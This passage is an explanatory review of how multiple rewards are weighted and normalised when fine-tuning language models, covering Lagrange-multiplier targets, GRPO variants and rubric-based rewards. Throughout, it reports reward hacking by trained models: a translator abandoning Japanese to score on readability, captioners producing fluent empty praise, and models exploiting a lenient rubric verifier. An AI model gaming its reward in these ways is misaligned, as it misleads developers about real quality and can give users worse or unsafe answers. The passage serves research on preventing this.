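- The intent reward is 1 if a classifier puts the model's reply in the same category as the original, such as a question or a piece of information, and 0 otherwise.

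Human ratings would have been expensive, so the researchers treated the average of six other automatic measures as the true quality. Three measure overlap with the original reply, and three measure the variety and length of the model's text. The researchers chose measures that would fall if training pushed either reward too far, and did not intend them to represent human preferences.

The researchers first trained models on one reward at a time, without a KL penalty, to find the proxy points. With each reward, the evaluation score rose and then fell.

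Proxy points found separately for each reward may not be the best pair of targets, because the rewards can be correlated. If both favour longer replies, for example, raising one also raises the other, and the replies might become too long before either score reaches the value at which it would cause harm alone. The researchers therefore plotted the evaluation score against both rewards, fitted a smooth surface, and found its highest point, which differed from the pair of separate proxy points. This point is only an estimate, because it lies on the fitted surface and no training run had necessarily reached it.

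### Turning a target into a weight

Most training maximises the reward and penalises KL divergence from the starting model. In their best-performing methods, Moskovitz and colleagues instead trained the model to stay as close as possible to its starting point while requiring each component of the reward to reach a target. The targets were 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. Without them, the best strategy would be not to change the model at all.

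A Lagrange multiplier enforces each condition. It is a number that the algorithm adjusts during training according to how far the score is from its target. If θ is the target and v is the current average score, the basic update is

ξ ← ξ + η(θ − v),

where ξ is the multiplier and η sets the size of the adjustment. The multiplier rises when the score is too low and falls when it is too high. The component's weight is tanh(ξ), which always lies between −1 and 1. Many developers already adjust the KL penalty in a similar way, by raising its weight when the model has moved further from its starting point than they want.

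The next table shows the intent reward over six updates, with invented scores, η = 5 and a multiplier that starts at zero. It omits a factor in the published method that slows the updates when the weight is near its limits. The last column applies a simpler rule from *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), which uses the multiplier itself as the weight and never lets it fall below zero.

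| Update | Average score | Target minus score | Multiplier ξ | Weight, tanh(ξ) | Weight with a floor of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | +0.08 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.44 | +0.04 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.54 | −0.06 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.56 | −0.08 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.50 | −0.02 | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0 |

The score reaches its target at the third update, but the weight is still 0.54 because the multiplier adds up the earlier shortfalls. The score has to exceed the target before the weight starts to fall. By the fifth update the weight is negative, so training favours replies with a lower intent score and pushes the average back towards 0.48. If the weight can't fall below zero, the intent reward can stop pushing the score up but can't push it down, so training on a correlated reward could still raise the score.

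The algorithm then combines the advantages as

A = (2 − w₁ − w₂)A_KL + w₁A₁ + w₂A₂,

where w₁ and w₂ are the two weights, A₁ and A₂ are the advantages from the two rewards, and A_KL is the advantage for staying near the starting model. If METEOR's weight is 0.20, the weight on A_KL is 1.26 at the third update and 2.00 at the sixth. Once the intent reward has passed its target, training therefore puts more effort into keeping the model close to where it began.

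A target is also easier to interpret than a weight. A developer can more easily decide that 70% of claims should have support than that relevance should have a weight of 0.1. But the target applies to the average across answers, so a model could meet it by mixing very precise and very imprecise ones. VeriScore's cap on recall, by contrast, applies to each answer separately.

### How well targets worked in dialogue

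Moskovitz and colleagues compared five ways of training:

| Method | What training tries to do |
|---|---|
| Fixed weights | Maximise the weighted sum, with a limit on KL divergence |
| Squared-error penalty | Bring both scores to their targets, with fixed weights on the errors |
| Minimum targets | Stay near the starting model, with each score at or above its target |
| Maximum targets | Maximise the weighted sum, with each score at or below its target |
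| Exact targets | Stay near the starting model, with each score equal to its target |

The researchers trained with each method in five 128,000-step runs, using a different random seed for each run. Finding the proxy points had taken ten runs, so they also tried ten settings for the fixed weights to make the comparison fair.

Exact and minimum targets led to the highest evaluation scores, and exact targets did slightly better at the end. With minimum targets, the intent score kept rising past its proxy point, which may explain the difference. Maximum targets kept both scores low enough but performed worse, probably because training was less stable. This method rewards the model for raising the same scores that the constraints hold down, and in one published run the weights and scores swung widely.

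The researchers also tested whether it mattered where the targets were set. With targets 10% lower, the evaluation score rose faster at first but levelled off at a lower value. With targets 10% higher, training pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful, and the final result was worse. Targets that allowed for correlation did better than the two separate proxy points. When training ran three times as long, exact targets gave more stable results than fixed weights.

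These results support the method, but the task was easy to control. There were only two rewards, and the same six measures were used to choose the targets and evaluate the final models. Several of those measures compare the text with the same original reply as METEOR does, so they are not very independent of the reward. The replies were also poor. In one conversation, a speaker was upset about not getting into New York University. The model trained with exact targets asked, "What did you do?", while the original reply expressed sympathy.

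### Finding the targets in one run

Ten preliminary runs with a large model would take a lot of compute, so Moskovitz and colleagues tested a version that searches for the targets during training. It uses the Nelder–Mead method, which finds the highest point of a function by comparing values at a few points, without needing its slope.

With two rewards, the search works as follows:

1. The algorithm starts with three pairs of targets, close to the scores of the untrained model.
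2. It trains the model towards each pair and measures the evaluation score when the model gets there.
3. It drops the worst pair and tries a new one on the opposite side of the other two.
4. It moves further in that direction if the new pair does well, and otherwise tries pairs closer in.

Some pairs of target scores are impossible to reach, such as a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score. The algorithm therefore spends at most an eighth of the run on any one pair. If the model hasn't reached the targets by then, the algorithm evaluates it anyway.

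The search achieved strong results in a single run of 256,000 steps, whereas ten preliminary runs and one final run of 128,000 steps each take about 1.4 million. But in one published example, the search stopped at a local peak instead of the best pair of targets. The range of achievable targets was also small, so at least one of the starting pairs may already have been fairly good. The search would probably be harder with more components or a wider range.

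Both versions need a trusted measure of quality. The one-run version needs fewer training steps, but it still requires repeated measurements of the evaluation score during training. For factual writing, this could mean asking people at many stages of training whether the answers are accurate and useful. If an automatic measure were good enough, the developer could use it as the reward, although the model might then learn to game that measure too.

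### A test with larger models

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) used exact targets as a baseline for their own method. They trained Alpaca-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, against learned reward models with 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters. As in the experiment by Gao and colleagues, a larger reward model provided the true score. It had 8 billion parameters and was trained on 57,000 pairs of answers.

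The test changed the original method in several ways. It used one learned reward model instead of two simple rewards, so it could check the cap on a score but not the balance between scores. The researchers located the proxy point in several runs and used the most cautious estimate. The tanh function made the multiplier respond too slowly for training with relatively few steps, so they clipped the multiplier to the range from −1 to 1 instead.

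The multiplier kept the proxy score near its target, but the true score continued to change. Training was also unstable, and response length varied unpredictably. Dai and colleagues conclude that the proxy score alone may not be enough to detect when over-optimisation begins.

Holding a score steady doesn't guarantee consistent quality, because a model can reach the same score with very different answers. For example, four of the models the Meta group trained had almost the same precision but very different win rates, so a developer could not have predicted from a precision target which of them to expect.

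Dai and colleagues instead discourage the model from writing text that the reward model can't judge well. Their reward model also learns to predict the next token in the answers it was trained on. If the reward model gives a token a probability below 0.0001, the algorithm treats the token as unfamiliar and assigns it a very low value. In three runs of ordinary PPO, the reward model agreed with the true score in 72% to 76% of comparisons when the response contained only familiar tokens, and in 58% to 62% when it contained any unfamiliar ones. With the new method, the true score rose throughout training for all three sizes of reward model.

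This result is a fair warning about relying on proxy points, but the comparison is not decisive, because the researchers tested their own method against an adapted version of someone else's and the true score came from another model. They also ran a test with GPT-4o in place of human judges, but it did not include the method with targets.

### Other ways to enforce a limit

Multipliers are common in safety training, where the limit is usually on a harmfulness score. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), the multiplier rises while the model exceeds the harm limit and falls while the model is within it, as in the worked example. A looser limit makes the model more helpful but less harmless, so the developer still has to choose a trade-off, but by setting a limit instead of a weight.

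The delay in the multiplier can make training swing back and forth. The usual mathematical guarantee covers only the average of the models produced during training, while a developer wants to use the last one. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proposes an update intended to make the final model converge too. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) avoids learned multipliers and uses a penalty of

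λ × max(average harm − limit, 0).

The weight λ is fixed, and the penalty is zero whenever the average harm is within the limit. Fixing the weight removes the swings caused by a changing multiplier, but the developer has to choose a λ large enough to enforce the limit.

GRPO can cancel the effect of changing a multiplier because it divides reward differences by the standard deviation within each group. If the responses differ only in their harm penalty, doubling the multiplier doubles both the differences and the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) describes how a larger multiplier mainly weakens the training signal from harmless prompts when GRPO uses one standard deviation for the whole batch. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) avoids the cancellation by calculating a separate advantage for each component before applying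 the multipliers.

### Weights that follow the training signal

Some newer methods adjust the weights without setting targets. The simpler of two methods from Lu and colleagues keeps the checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) that no other checkpoint matches or beats on every score. The method multiplies the next rewards by up to 2 if a new checkpoint improves on this set, and by 0.5 if it doesn't.

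The tests used mathematical problems, Qwen3-8B, and scores for accuracy, brevity and clarity. They compared the new method with three sets of fixed weights under each of three training algorithms. The new method had higher average accuracy in seven of the nine comparisons and was better on all three scores in four. However, multiplying the whole reward by one factor doesn't change the balance between its components, and in the original version of GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation would also cancel that factor. Some of the differences in the GRPO comparisons may therefore be due to chance.

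Their other method does change the balance. It calculates how each objective would change the model's parameters and gives more weight to objectives whose changes align with the overall direction of improvement. This requires extra calculations for every objective at every step.

He and colleagues wanted a method that needs less computation. Their Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting (SAW) sets each score's weight in proportion to its coefficient of variation, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean. In one of their examples, four responses score close to 1 on a skill the model has nearly mastered, with random differences of about 0.03. On a second skill, one response scores 0.04 and the others score 0, so that response is 0.03 above average. If it happens to be 0.03 below average on the first skill, the two differences cancel under equal weights and its progress earns no advantage.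 The coefficients of variation for the two skills are about 0.02 and 1.7, so SAW would give the second skill about 99% of the weight.

The next table compares SAW against equal weights and against the gradient-based method from Lu and colleagues. GDPO is the variant of GRPO that standardises each score separately. Tool accuracy is measured on a public benchmark for calling software functions, and summaries are scored out of 20. The summarisation results and the times are for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

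| Training | Tool accuracy, 1.5B model | Tool accuracy, 3B model | Summary score | Seconds per tool-training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, equal weights | 32.55% | 36.27% | 18.20 | 69 |
| GRPO, gradient-based weights | 33.41% | 35.60% | 18.76 | 180 |
| GRPO, SAW | 33.53% | 36.35% | 18.80 | 70 |
| GDPO, equal weights | 33.82% | 35.58% | 18.80 | 72 |
| GDPO, gradient-based weights | 33.93% | 36.43% | 18.94 | 186 |
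| GDPO, SAW | 34.02% | 36.62% | 19.07 | 73 |

SAW did better than equal weights in every comparison and added less than 3% to the training time, while the gradient-based method more than doubled it. But the gains in tool accuracy were only 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points. The results average four evaluations of each model, so they don't show how much results would vary between training runs. The same model judged the summaries in training and testing, so the gain there may partly reflect adaptation to that judge. All the experiments used only two rewards.

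SAW also assumes that a score with more variation contains more useful information. For a reward of 0 or 1 with an average of p, the coefficient of variation is √((1 − p)/p). This is 3 if 10% of responses succeed and 0.33 if 90% do, so a rarely achieved goal gets a large weight even if the developer considers it unimportant. He and colleagues let developers multiply the result by a fixed priority, but developers then have to choose a weight again.

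In a reward for factual writing, SAW could easily give the judge most of the weight. If the judge accepts half the answers, its scores have a coefficient of variation of 1. If precision averages 0.68 with a standard deviation of 0.17, its coefficient is 0.25. SAW would then give the judge 80% of the weight, even if many of its verdicts were wrong. The method also doesn't detect over-optimisation, because a score that has begun to mislead can still vary widely between responses.

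## How does the training algorithm change the balance between scores?

A score that varies more between responses to the same prompt has more influence on training, so the weights in a reward formula don't fully determine the balance between scores. In 2025 and 2026 several groups rescaled the scores individually before adding them, and most of their models improved. But rescaling also changes the trade-off between scores from one prompt to the next.

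### Spread matters as much as weight

A score with weight w and standard deviation σ within a group of responses contributes differences of size wσ to the total reward. The Meta reward gives precision a weight of 1 and the judge's verdict a weight of 0.1. If precision has a standard deviation of 0.17 and half the answers win the judge's comparison, giving the verdict a standard deviation of 0.5, the contributions are 0.17 and 0.05. Precision therefore has 3.4 times as much influence as the verdict, although its weight is ten times as large.

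Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive a general rule for large groups. The correlation between score i and the advantage is

(σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σσᵢ),

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of the score, σ is that of the total reward, and Xᵢ is the sum of the score's covariances with the other scores. A correlation near 1 means that training favours responses that do well on that score, and a correlation near 0 means that training mostly ignores it. If two unrelated scores have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the formula gives correlations of 0.20 and 0.98.

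This gets worse when the scores conflict. If the same two scores have a correlation of −0.5, the formula gives −0.33 for the first and 0.98 for the second. Training then pushes the first score down, because responses that do well on the second tend to do badly on the first.

The last step of GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total. Within a group, this scales every component's contribution by the same factor, so it doesn't cause this imbalance. Dr. GRPO and the Meta group's version, which only subtract the mean, have the same problem. The division does affect how the algorithm treats different groups, as a small example shows.

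### Two responses and two rewards

*GDPO*, published by NVIDIA in January 2026, considers two responses and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. If one response is better on one reward and they tie on the other, their totals might be 0 and 1. GRPO subtracts the average, 0.5, and divides by the standard deviation, 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If one response is better on both rewards, the totals are 0 and 2. The deviations from the average double, but so does the standard deviation, and the advantages are again −0.71 and +0.71. (These figures use the version of the standard deviation that divides by n − 1.)

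GDPO normalises each reward before adding them. For each response, it calculates

Aₖ = (rₖ − group mean of rₖ) / (group standard deviation of rₖ)

A = w₁A₁ + … + wₙAₙ

Â = (A − batch mean of A) / (batch standard deviation of A + ε),

where rₖ is the response's score on reward k, wₖ is the weight, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. When every response has the same score on a reward, that reward contributes nothing.

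| Outcome | Totals | GRPO | Mean subtracted only | GDPO, before the batch step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better on one reward, tied on the other | 0 and 1 | ±0.71 | ±0.50 | ±0.71 |
| Better on both | 0 and 2 | ±0.71 | ±1.00 | ±1.41 |
| Each better on one | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The batch step uses the responses to every prompt in the batch, so it keeps the second advantage twice as large as the first. It also stops the updates from growing as the developer adds rewards. Some of NVIDIA's runs without this step failed to converge.

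MO-GRPO, published four months earlier, uses the same group normalisation but adds the results with equal weights and has no batch step. The methods therefore give a score different amounts of influence:

| Method | Influence of a score within a group |
|---|---|
| GRPO | Weight × spread |
| Mean subtracted only | Weight × spread |
| MO-GRPO | The same for every score |
| GDPO | Weight |

The table assumes that the scores are unrelated and that all of them vary within the group. Under MO-GRPO, multiplying a score by ten changes nothing, so a weight inside the reward function has no effect. Under GDPO, the developer has to choose the weights again. With Meta's weights of 1 and 0.1, precision would have ten times as much influence as the judge, up from 3.4 times in the earlier example. Switching to GDPO without raising μ could therefore increase the reward for padding.

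The NVIDIA researchers also count how many different advantages each method can produce, and argue that GDPO's larger number gives a more informative signal. That is weak evidence, since adding a random score would also produce more distinct values, and the training results are a better test. One of their examples is also mistaken. Three responses score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, so every total is 1 and GRPO gives them all an advantage of zero. They say GDPO would give non-zero advantages, but the normalised scores are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for the first reward and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 for the second, so with equal weights they also add up to zero for each response.

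### What happened in NVIDIA's experiments

In the first task, models called software tools and received a correctness score from −3 to 3 and a format score of 0 or 1. The researchers trained two Qwen2.5 models for 100 steps with four responses per prompt, and averaged the results of five runs. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 30.2% with GRPO and 32.8% with GDPO, and the share of correctly formatted responses was 76.3% with GRPO and 80.7% with GDPO. For the 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 39.2% with GRPO and 40.9% with GDPO, while the rate of correct formatting differed little.

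GRPO without division by the standard deviation reached 29.3% accuracy on the smaller model, but none of the model's responses had the correct format, probably because the correctness score has a wide range. Suppose one response in a group of four earns one point more than the others for format, and all four tie on correctness. In another group, one response scores 3 for correctness and the others −3, and all four tie on format. Standard GRPO gives the better response an advantage of 1.5 in both groups. Subtracting only the mean gives it 0.75 in the first group and 4.5 in the second, so the format difference has a sixth of the effect of the correctness difference.

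The tool-calling results from He and colleagues are less favourable to GDPO. With equal weights, it scored 1.3 percentage points higher than GRPO on their smaller model and 0.7 points lower on the larger one.

The second task was mathematics. It used the correctness and length rewards described earlier, each 0 or 1, with a limit of 4,000 tokens. The table shows results on the 30 AIME problems, averaged over 16 attempts at each.

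| Model | Accuracy: before / GRPO / GDPO | Over the limit: before / GRPO / GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% / 23.1% / 29.4% | 91.5% / 10.8% / 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% / 50.2% / 53.1% | 85.6% / 2.1% / 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% / 54.6% / 56.9% | 71.3% / 2.5% / 0.1% |

Models trained with GDPO lost less accuracy on these problems than those trained with GRPO, but no model became more accurate than it was before training. Across three models and five sets of problems, the GDPO versions were more accurate in ten of the 15 comparisons, equally accurate in one and less accurate in four. They exceeded the length limit less often in all 15.

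GRPO training collapsed with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Both GRPO and GDPO reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered, but after about 400 steps it declined again under GRPO, and GRPO's longest responses grew sharply. GDPO kept improving on both measures. The NVIDIA researchers attribute GRPO's decline to inaccurate advantage estimates.

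The programming experiments added a third reward for code that runs without errors. Models trained with GDPO and GRPO passed similar shares of the tests, within 0.7 percentage points of each other on all four benchmarks, but the GDPO models produced fewer bugs and fewer overlong responses.

### When one reward takes over

Ichihara and colleagues describe it as a form of reward hacking when one score dominates, because the model raises the total by sacrificing a quality the developer also wanted. Their clearest example is translation from English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy (BLEURT) and another for how easy the Japanese is to read (jReadability). The jReadability scores varied more between responses.

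Llama-3.2-3B, trained with GRPO to translate English into Japanese, learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese at all. One output was a simple English paraphrase, which scored 0.99 for readability. Average readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while BLEURT fell from 0.65 to 0.60. GPT-4o-mini preferred this model's translations to the original model's in only 35.6% of comparisons. With MO-GRPO, readability was 0.69, BLEURT was 0.66, and the win rate against the original model was 68.8%.

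The same thing happened with Chinese. The original Llama model failed to answer in Chinese 14.7% of the time. Training with GRPO raised this to 68.7% and Dr. GRPO raised it to 70.7%, while MO-GRPO lowered it to 5.6%. The similar results for GRPO and Dr. GRPO fit the theory, since both add the scores before normalising.

MO-GRPO also did better in an artificial test with 50 possible actions and three scores, over five random seeds. The method reduces the influence of the most variable score, which was bound to help here because that score was also the least informative. All three scores had the same underlying value for each action, but their noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1, and the second score also included a negative fraction of the first.

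Equal influence is less useful when the scores conflict. In a third experiment, one score came from a reward model and tended to be higher for longer answers, while the other was higher for answers close to a reference length. MO-GRPO barely changed either score. For Qwen, the first went from 5.55 to 5.51 and the second from 0.42 to 0.44. GRPO raised the first to 5.81 and lowered the second to 0.36. Ichihara and colleagues argue that staying close to the original model is best when both scores matter, but the training may then have achieved little.

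### Tests by other groups

In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) at Apple trained models to describe images. Their reward resembles the three-part reward for factual writing. Precision is the share of a caption's statements that are correct and refer to something a person could point to in the image. Recall is the share of a reference caption's details that the new caption covers. A language score measures clarity, fluency and coherence.

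The comparison of the two orders of normalisation used Qwen2.5-VL-3B with the same three rewards and equal weights. DCScore measures correctness and completeness, CaptionQA tests how well captions help answer questions about the image, and CapArena compares captions in pairs.

| Training | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
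| Normalised separately | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |
| Added first | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 | 96 |
| Separately, no precision reward | 41.2 | 73.6 | −13.8 | 163 |
| Separately, no recall reward | 51.8 | 74.9 | −19.3 | 152 |
| Separately, no language reward | 53.4 | 76.3 | −51.0 | 375 |

On all three tests, adding the rewards before normalising them made the model perform worse than it had before training. The comparison also seems to have omitted GDPO's batch step, so the order of normalisation may not explain the whole difference.

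The last rows show that the rewards conflict. Without the language reward, captions became much longer and scored slightly better on the two content tests, but lost far more often in direct comparisons. This resembles the padding in Meta's ablation. Separate normalisation let the language reward counter the pressure from precision and recall, but didn't remove the conflict.

Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner comparison in *Two is better than one*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematical problems without giving it the correct answers. One reward measured how many of the model's seven sampled answers agreed, and the other measured how confident the model was in its choice of words. The two runs used the same prompts, weights, optimiser and random seed, and the overall size of the advantages was about the same, so only the order of normalisation differed.

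On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, accuracy peaked at 73.0% when Joarder and colleagues normalised the rewards separately and at 69.4% when they added the rewards before normalising. By step 280 the gap had grown, with accuracies of 67.2% and 46.5% respectively. They also measured how strongly each reward affected the model's token probabilities. The confidence reward's effect was 10 to 20 times as strong as the agreement reward's when they added the rewards first, but the two were about equal with separate normalisation.

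Both runs included an extra penalty on the small share of tokens most responsible for making the model overconfident. In a separate run with normalised rewards but without this penalty, accuracy fell from 56.6% at step 240 to 1.1% at step 260. Each result comes from a single run, but a drop that large is hard to explain by chance.

Two other studies report smaller or less precise benefits. Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LightningRL*, rewarded a diffusion language model, which generates several tokens at once, for accuracy and speed. Removing only the separate normalisation made learning slower and noisier and lowered the peak reward. Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026), in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, found that a system for answering questions about images was about 2% more accurate on average when trained with GDPO than with GRPO.

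### Dividing by the spread changes the goal

A developer who chooses a weighted sum of rewards has decided that responses with the same sum are equally good. Ye and colleagues nevertheless object that GRPO can't distinguish between such responses. GDPO also reduces each response to one number. Within a group, it ranks responses by a weighted sum in which reward k has an effective weight of wₖ/σₖ. The trade-off between the rewards therefore differs between groups, because σₖ does.

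Suppose that in a group of 16 responses to a mathematical problem, eight are correct and 15 are within the length limit. In an ordinary sum with equal weights, being correct and being within the limit are each worth one point. Normalisation divides each score by its standard deviation, which is about 0.52 for correctness and 0.25 for length, so being correct becomes worth 1.9 points and being within the limit becomes worth 4. The limit then counts about twice as much as correctness in training, although the developer gave them equal weights.

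This may partly explain GDPO's better control of length in NVIDIA's experiments. Overlong responses were rare late in training, so each one received a large penalty. A large penalty is useful if the check is reliable, as a token count is. But if a fact-checker or judge wrongly fails one response in 16, normalising the score magnifies that mistake too.

Scores on a continuous scale can cause a similar problem. The next table shows invented scores for four answers, with the two components weighted equally.

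| Answer | Precision | Relevance | Advantage, added first | Advantage, normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.70 | +1.15 | −0.06 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.71 | +0.41 | +0.39 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.71 | −0.41 | −0.39 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.72 | −1.15 | +0.06 |

The relevance scores differ by at most 0.02, which could easily be noise in the judge. Normalising each score separately gives that difference as much influence as a 30-point difference in precision. As a result, the least precise answer ends up slightly ahead of the most precise one.

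Chen, van Krieken and colleagues say that ε stabilises a reward that is nearly constant within a group, but it does so only if ε is large compared with the reward's standard deviation. An ε of 0.0001 would make almost no difference here, because the relevance scores have a standard deviation of 0.008.

A related problem arises when all the responses to a prompt are wrong. Correctness then contributes nothing, and the only remaining signal favours shorter or faster wrong answers. Hu and colleagues found that such groups of responses often led to reward hacking, even though they normalised the rewards separately, so they discarded prompts with no correct responses.

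Subtracting only the mean, as the Meta group did, avoids these changes from prompt to prompt, so a point of precision always has the same value relative to a favourable verdict. But the developer then has to choose sensible scales for the scores. NVIDIA's tool-calling result shows what can happen when one score has a much wider range than another.

Ichihara and colleagues also tried normalising each reward with a fixed mean and standard deviation, estimated before training on an older translation dataset. This also prevented the reward hacking, though scores were slightly lower than with MO-GRPO. They conclude that putting the rewards on a reasonable scale matters more than normalising them within each group. Fixed values keep the trade-off stable, but they require a preliminary pass through the data and may not suit other kinds of text. They can also become outdated as the model improves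 and its scores vary less.

### A score that measures the wrong thing

Normalisation can give a neglected score its intended influence, but it can't make the score more accurate. In the Chinese translation experiment, the readability measure gave high scores to text that wasn't Chinese. Ichihara and colleagues tried to fix this by adding a large penalty for responses in another language.

| Training | Not in Chinese, original reward | Not in Chinese, with penalty | Win rate, original reward | Win rate, with penalty |
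|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 68.7% | 1.2% | 33.2% | 71.5% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 0.6% | 71.7% | 74.0% |

Once the reward penalised the exploit, MO-GRPO's lead in win rate shrank from 38.5 percentage points to 2.5. Separate normalisation had offset most of the effect of a bad measure, but correcting the measure worked about as well, even with ordinary GRPO.

NVIDIA's gate gives the length reward only to correct answers. Adding it to DeepSeek-R1-7B's training raised AIME accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% with GDPO. Only GDPO with the gate beat the 55.4% the model scored before this training. With GDPO, the gate also raised the share of overlong responses from 0.2% to 12.3%.

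Ye and colleagues kept the separate normalisation but made one component faulty by removing the rule that statements must refer to something a person could point to. The model then learned to write fluent commentary with little information. It described a picture of three stone blocks as "serene and contemplative" and praised the beauty of the natural world. DCScore fell to 39.2, CaptionQA to 63.5 and CapArena to −85.7, all below the untrained model's scores. CaptionQA and CapArena were even lower than when the researchers kept the rule but added the rewards before normalising.

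## Does a longer checklist of criteria close the gaps?

A longer checklist closes some gaps, but two remain. The model that grades the answers can mark a criterion as met when it isn't, and no list can cover every way an answer can be bad. Researchers at Scale AI, a company that produces training data, measured both problems in 2026. A better grader greatly reduced the first problem, but the answers still became longer and, according to AI judges, less accurate and less relevant.

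### How a checklist becomes a reward

The rewards described so far mostly combine two or three scores that apply to every prompt. Rubric-based training instead grades each answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that someone has usually written for that prompt alone. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used this method for medical and scientific questions. For each question, a language model read a reference answer and wrote a rubric, with 7.5 criteria on average. During training another model, the verifier, decided whether an answer met each criterion. The reward is

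R = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ),

where cⱼ is 1 if the verifier accepts criterion j and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is that criterion's weight. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfalls, which are errors to avoid, had a weight of 0.9.

One of their questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because rapid correction is risky. The table applies a shortened version of the rubric to two invented answers. The first applies the formula correctly and recommends the full 780 mEq. The second recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but shows no working.

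| Criterion | Weight | Full dose, strict verifier | Full dose, lenient verifier | Safe dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | No | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | 0.7 | No | No | Yes |
| Shows the calculation, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | No | Yes | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | Yes | No |
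| Interprets the base deficit | 0.3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Avoids giving the full dose without a warning | 0.9 | No | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **0.38** | **0.51** | **0.49** |

The first answer recommends about five times the reference dose, yet a strict verifier still gives it 0.38. If the verifier overlooks the second half of the fourth criterion, the reward rises to 0.51 and the dangerous answer scores higher than the safe one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that a weighted sum lets easy criteria make up for a missed critical one. Lengthening the list can make this worse, because each criterion then accounts for a smaller share of the reward.

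Gunjal and colleagues nevertheless report good results on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. On 1,000 of these conversations, a model trained with rubrics scored 35.9%. A model trained on a judge's overall rating scored 23.9%, or 31.7% if the judge could see a reference answer. The longer list of criteria helped a little. In a separate comparison, a model trained with the full rubrics scored 37.2%, while one trained with only the essential criteria scored 34.9%.

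GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards in training and also graded the main HealthBench results, so part of the gain may come from answers that suited this judge. This probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because rubric training also improved accuracy on multiple-choice science questions, which have an answer key.

### Training against a weak and a strong verifier

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much of such a gain is real. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in four runs that differed only in the prompts (12,519 medical or 19,806 science) and the verifier (GPT-4o-mini as a weak one or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one). A panel of three frontier models that took no part in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the answers with the same rubrics, so any difference between its scores and the verifier's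 comes from how each applied the criteria.

The main measure is the exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps, the researchers listed the criteria that the verifier accepted now but had rejected at the previous check. The rate is

(weight of newly accepted criteria that all three panel judges reject) / (weight of all newly accepted criteria).

If the newly accepted criteria have a total weight of 20 and the panel unanimously rejects criteria with a combined weight of 13, the rate is 65%. Mahmoud and colleagues regard the rate as a conservative estimate because one dissenting judge keeps a criterion out of the numerator.

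| Domain | Verifier | Agreement with panel before training | Verdicts that wrongly gave credit | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | 82.9% | 10.3% | 39% → 65% |
| Medicine | Strong | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21% |
| Science | Weak | 75.8% | 19.8% | 63% → 75% |
| Science | Strong | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28% |

Most of the model's apparent gains by the end of training with the weak verifier were not real, in the panel's judgment. This was hard to predict from the verifier's error rate before training. Only about one in ten of its medical verdicts on the original model's answers wrongly gave credit, but training reinforces whatever earns credit, even when the credit is mistaken. With the strong verifier, the rate of mistaken credit stayed lower and did not trend upward. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical prompts with the weak verifier,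 showed nearly the same rise of about 25 percentage points.

The exploitation rate can rise without any increase in exploitation, because it also rises when the model makes fewer real gains. Suppose the verifier wrongly accepts 39 criteria between two checks while the model learns to meet 61 others. If the real gains later fall to 21 and the mistakes stay at 39, the rate rises from 39% to 65%. Scores on HealthBench, which the researchers graded with yet another model, help to settle whether exploitation is increasing in medicine.

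| Training step | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4% | 21.4% |
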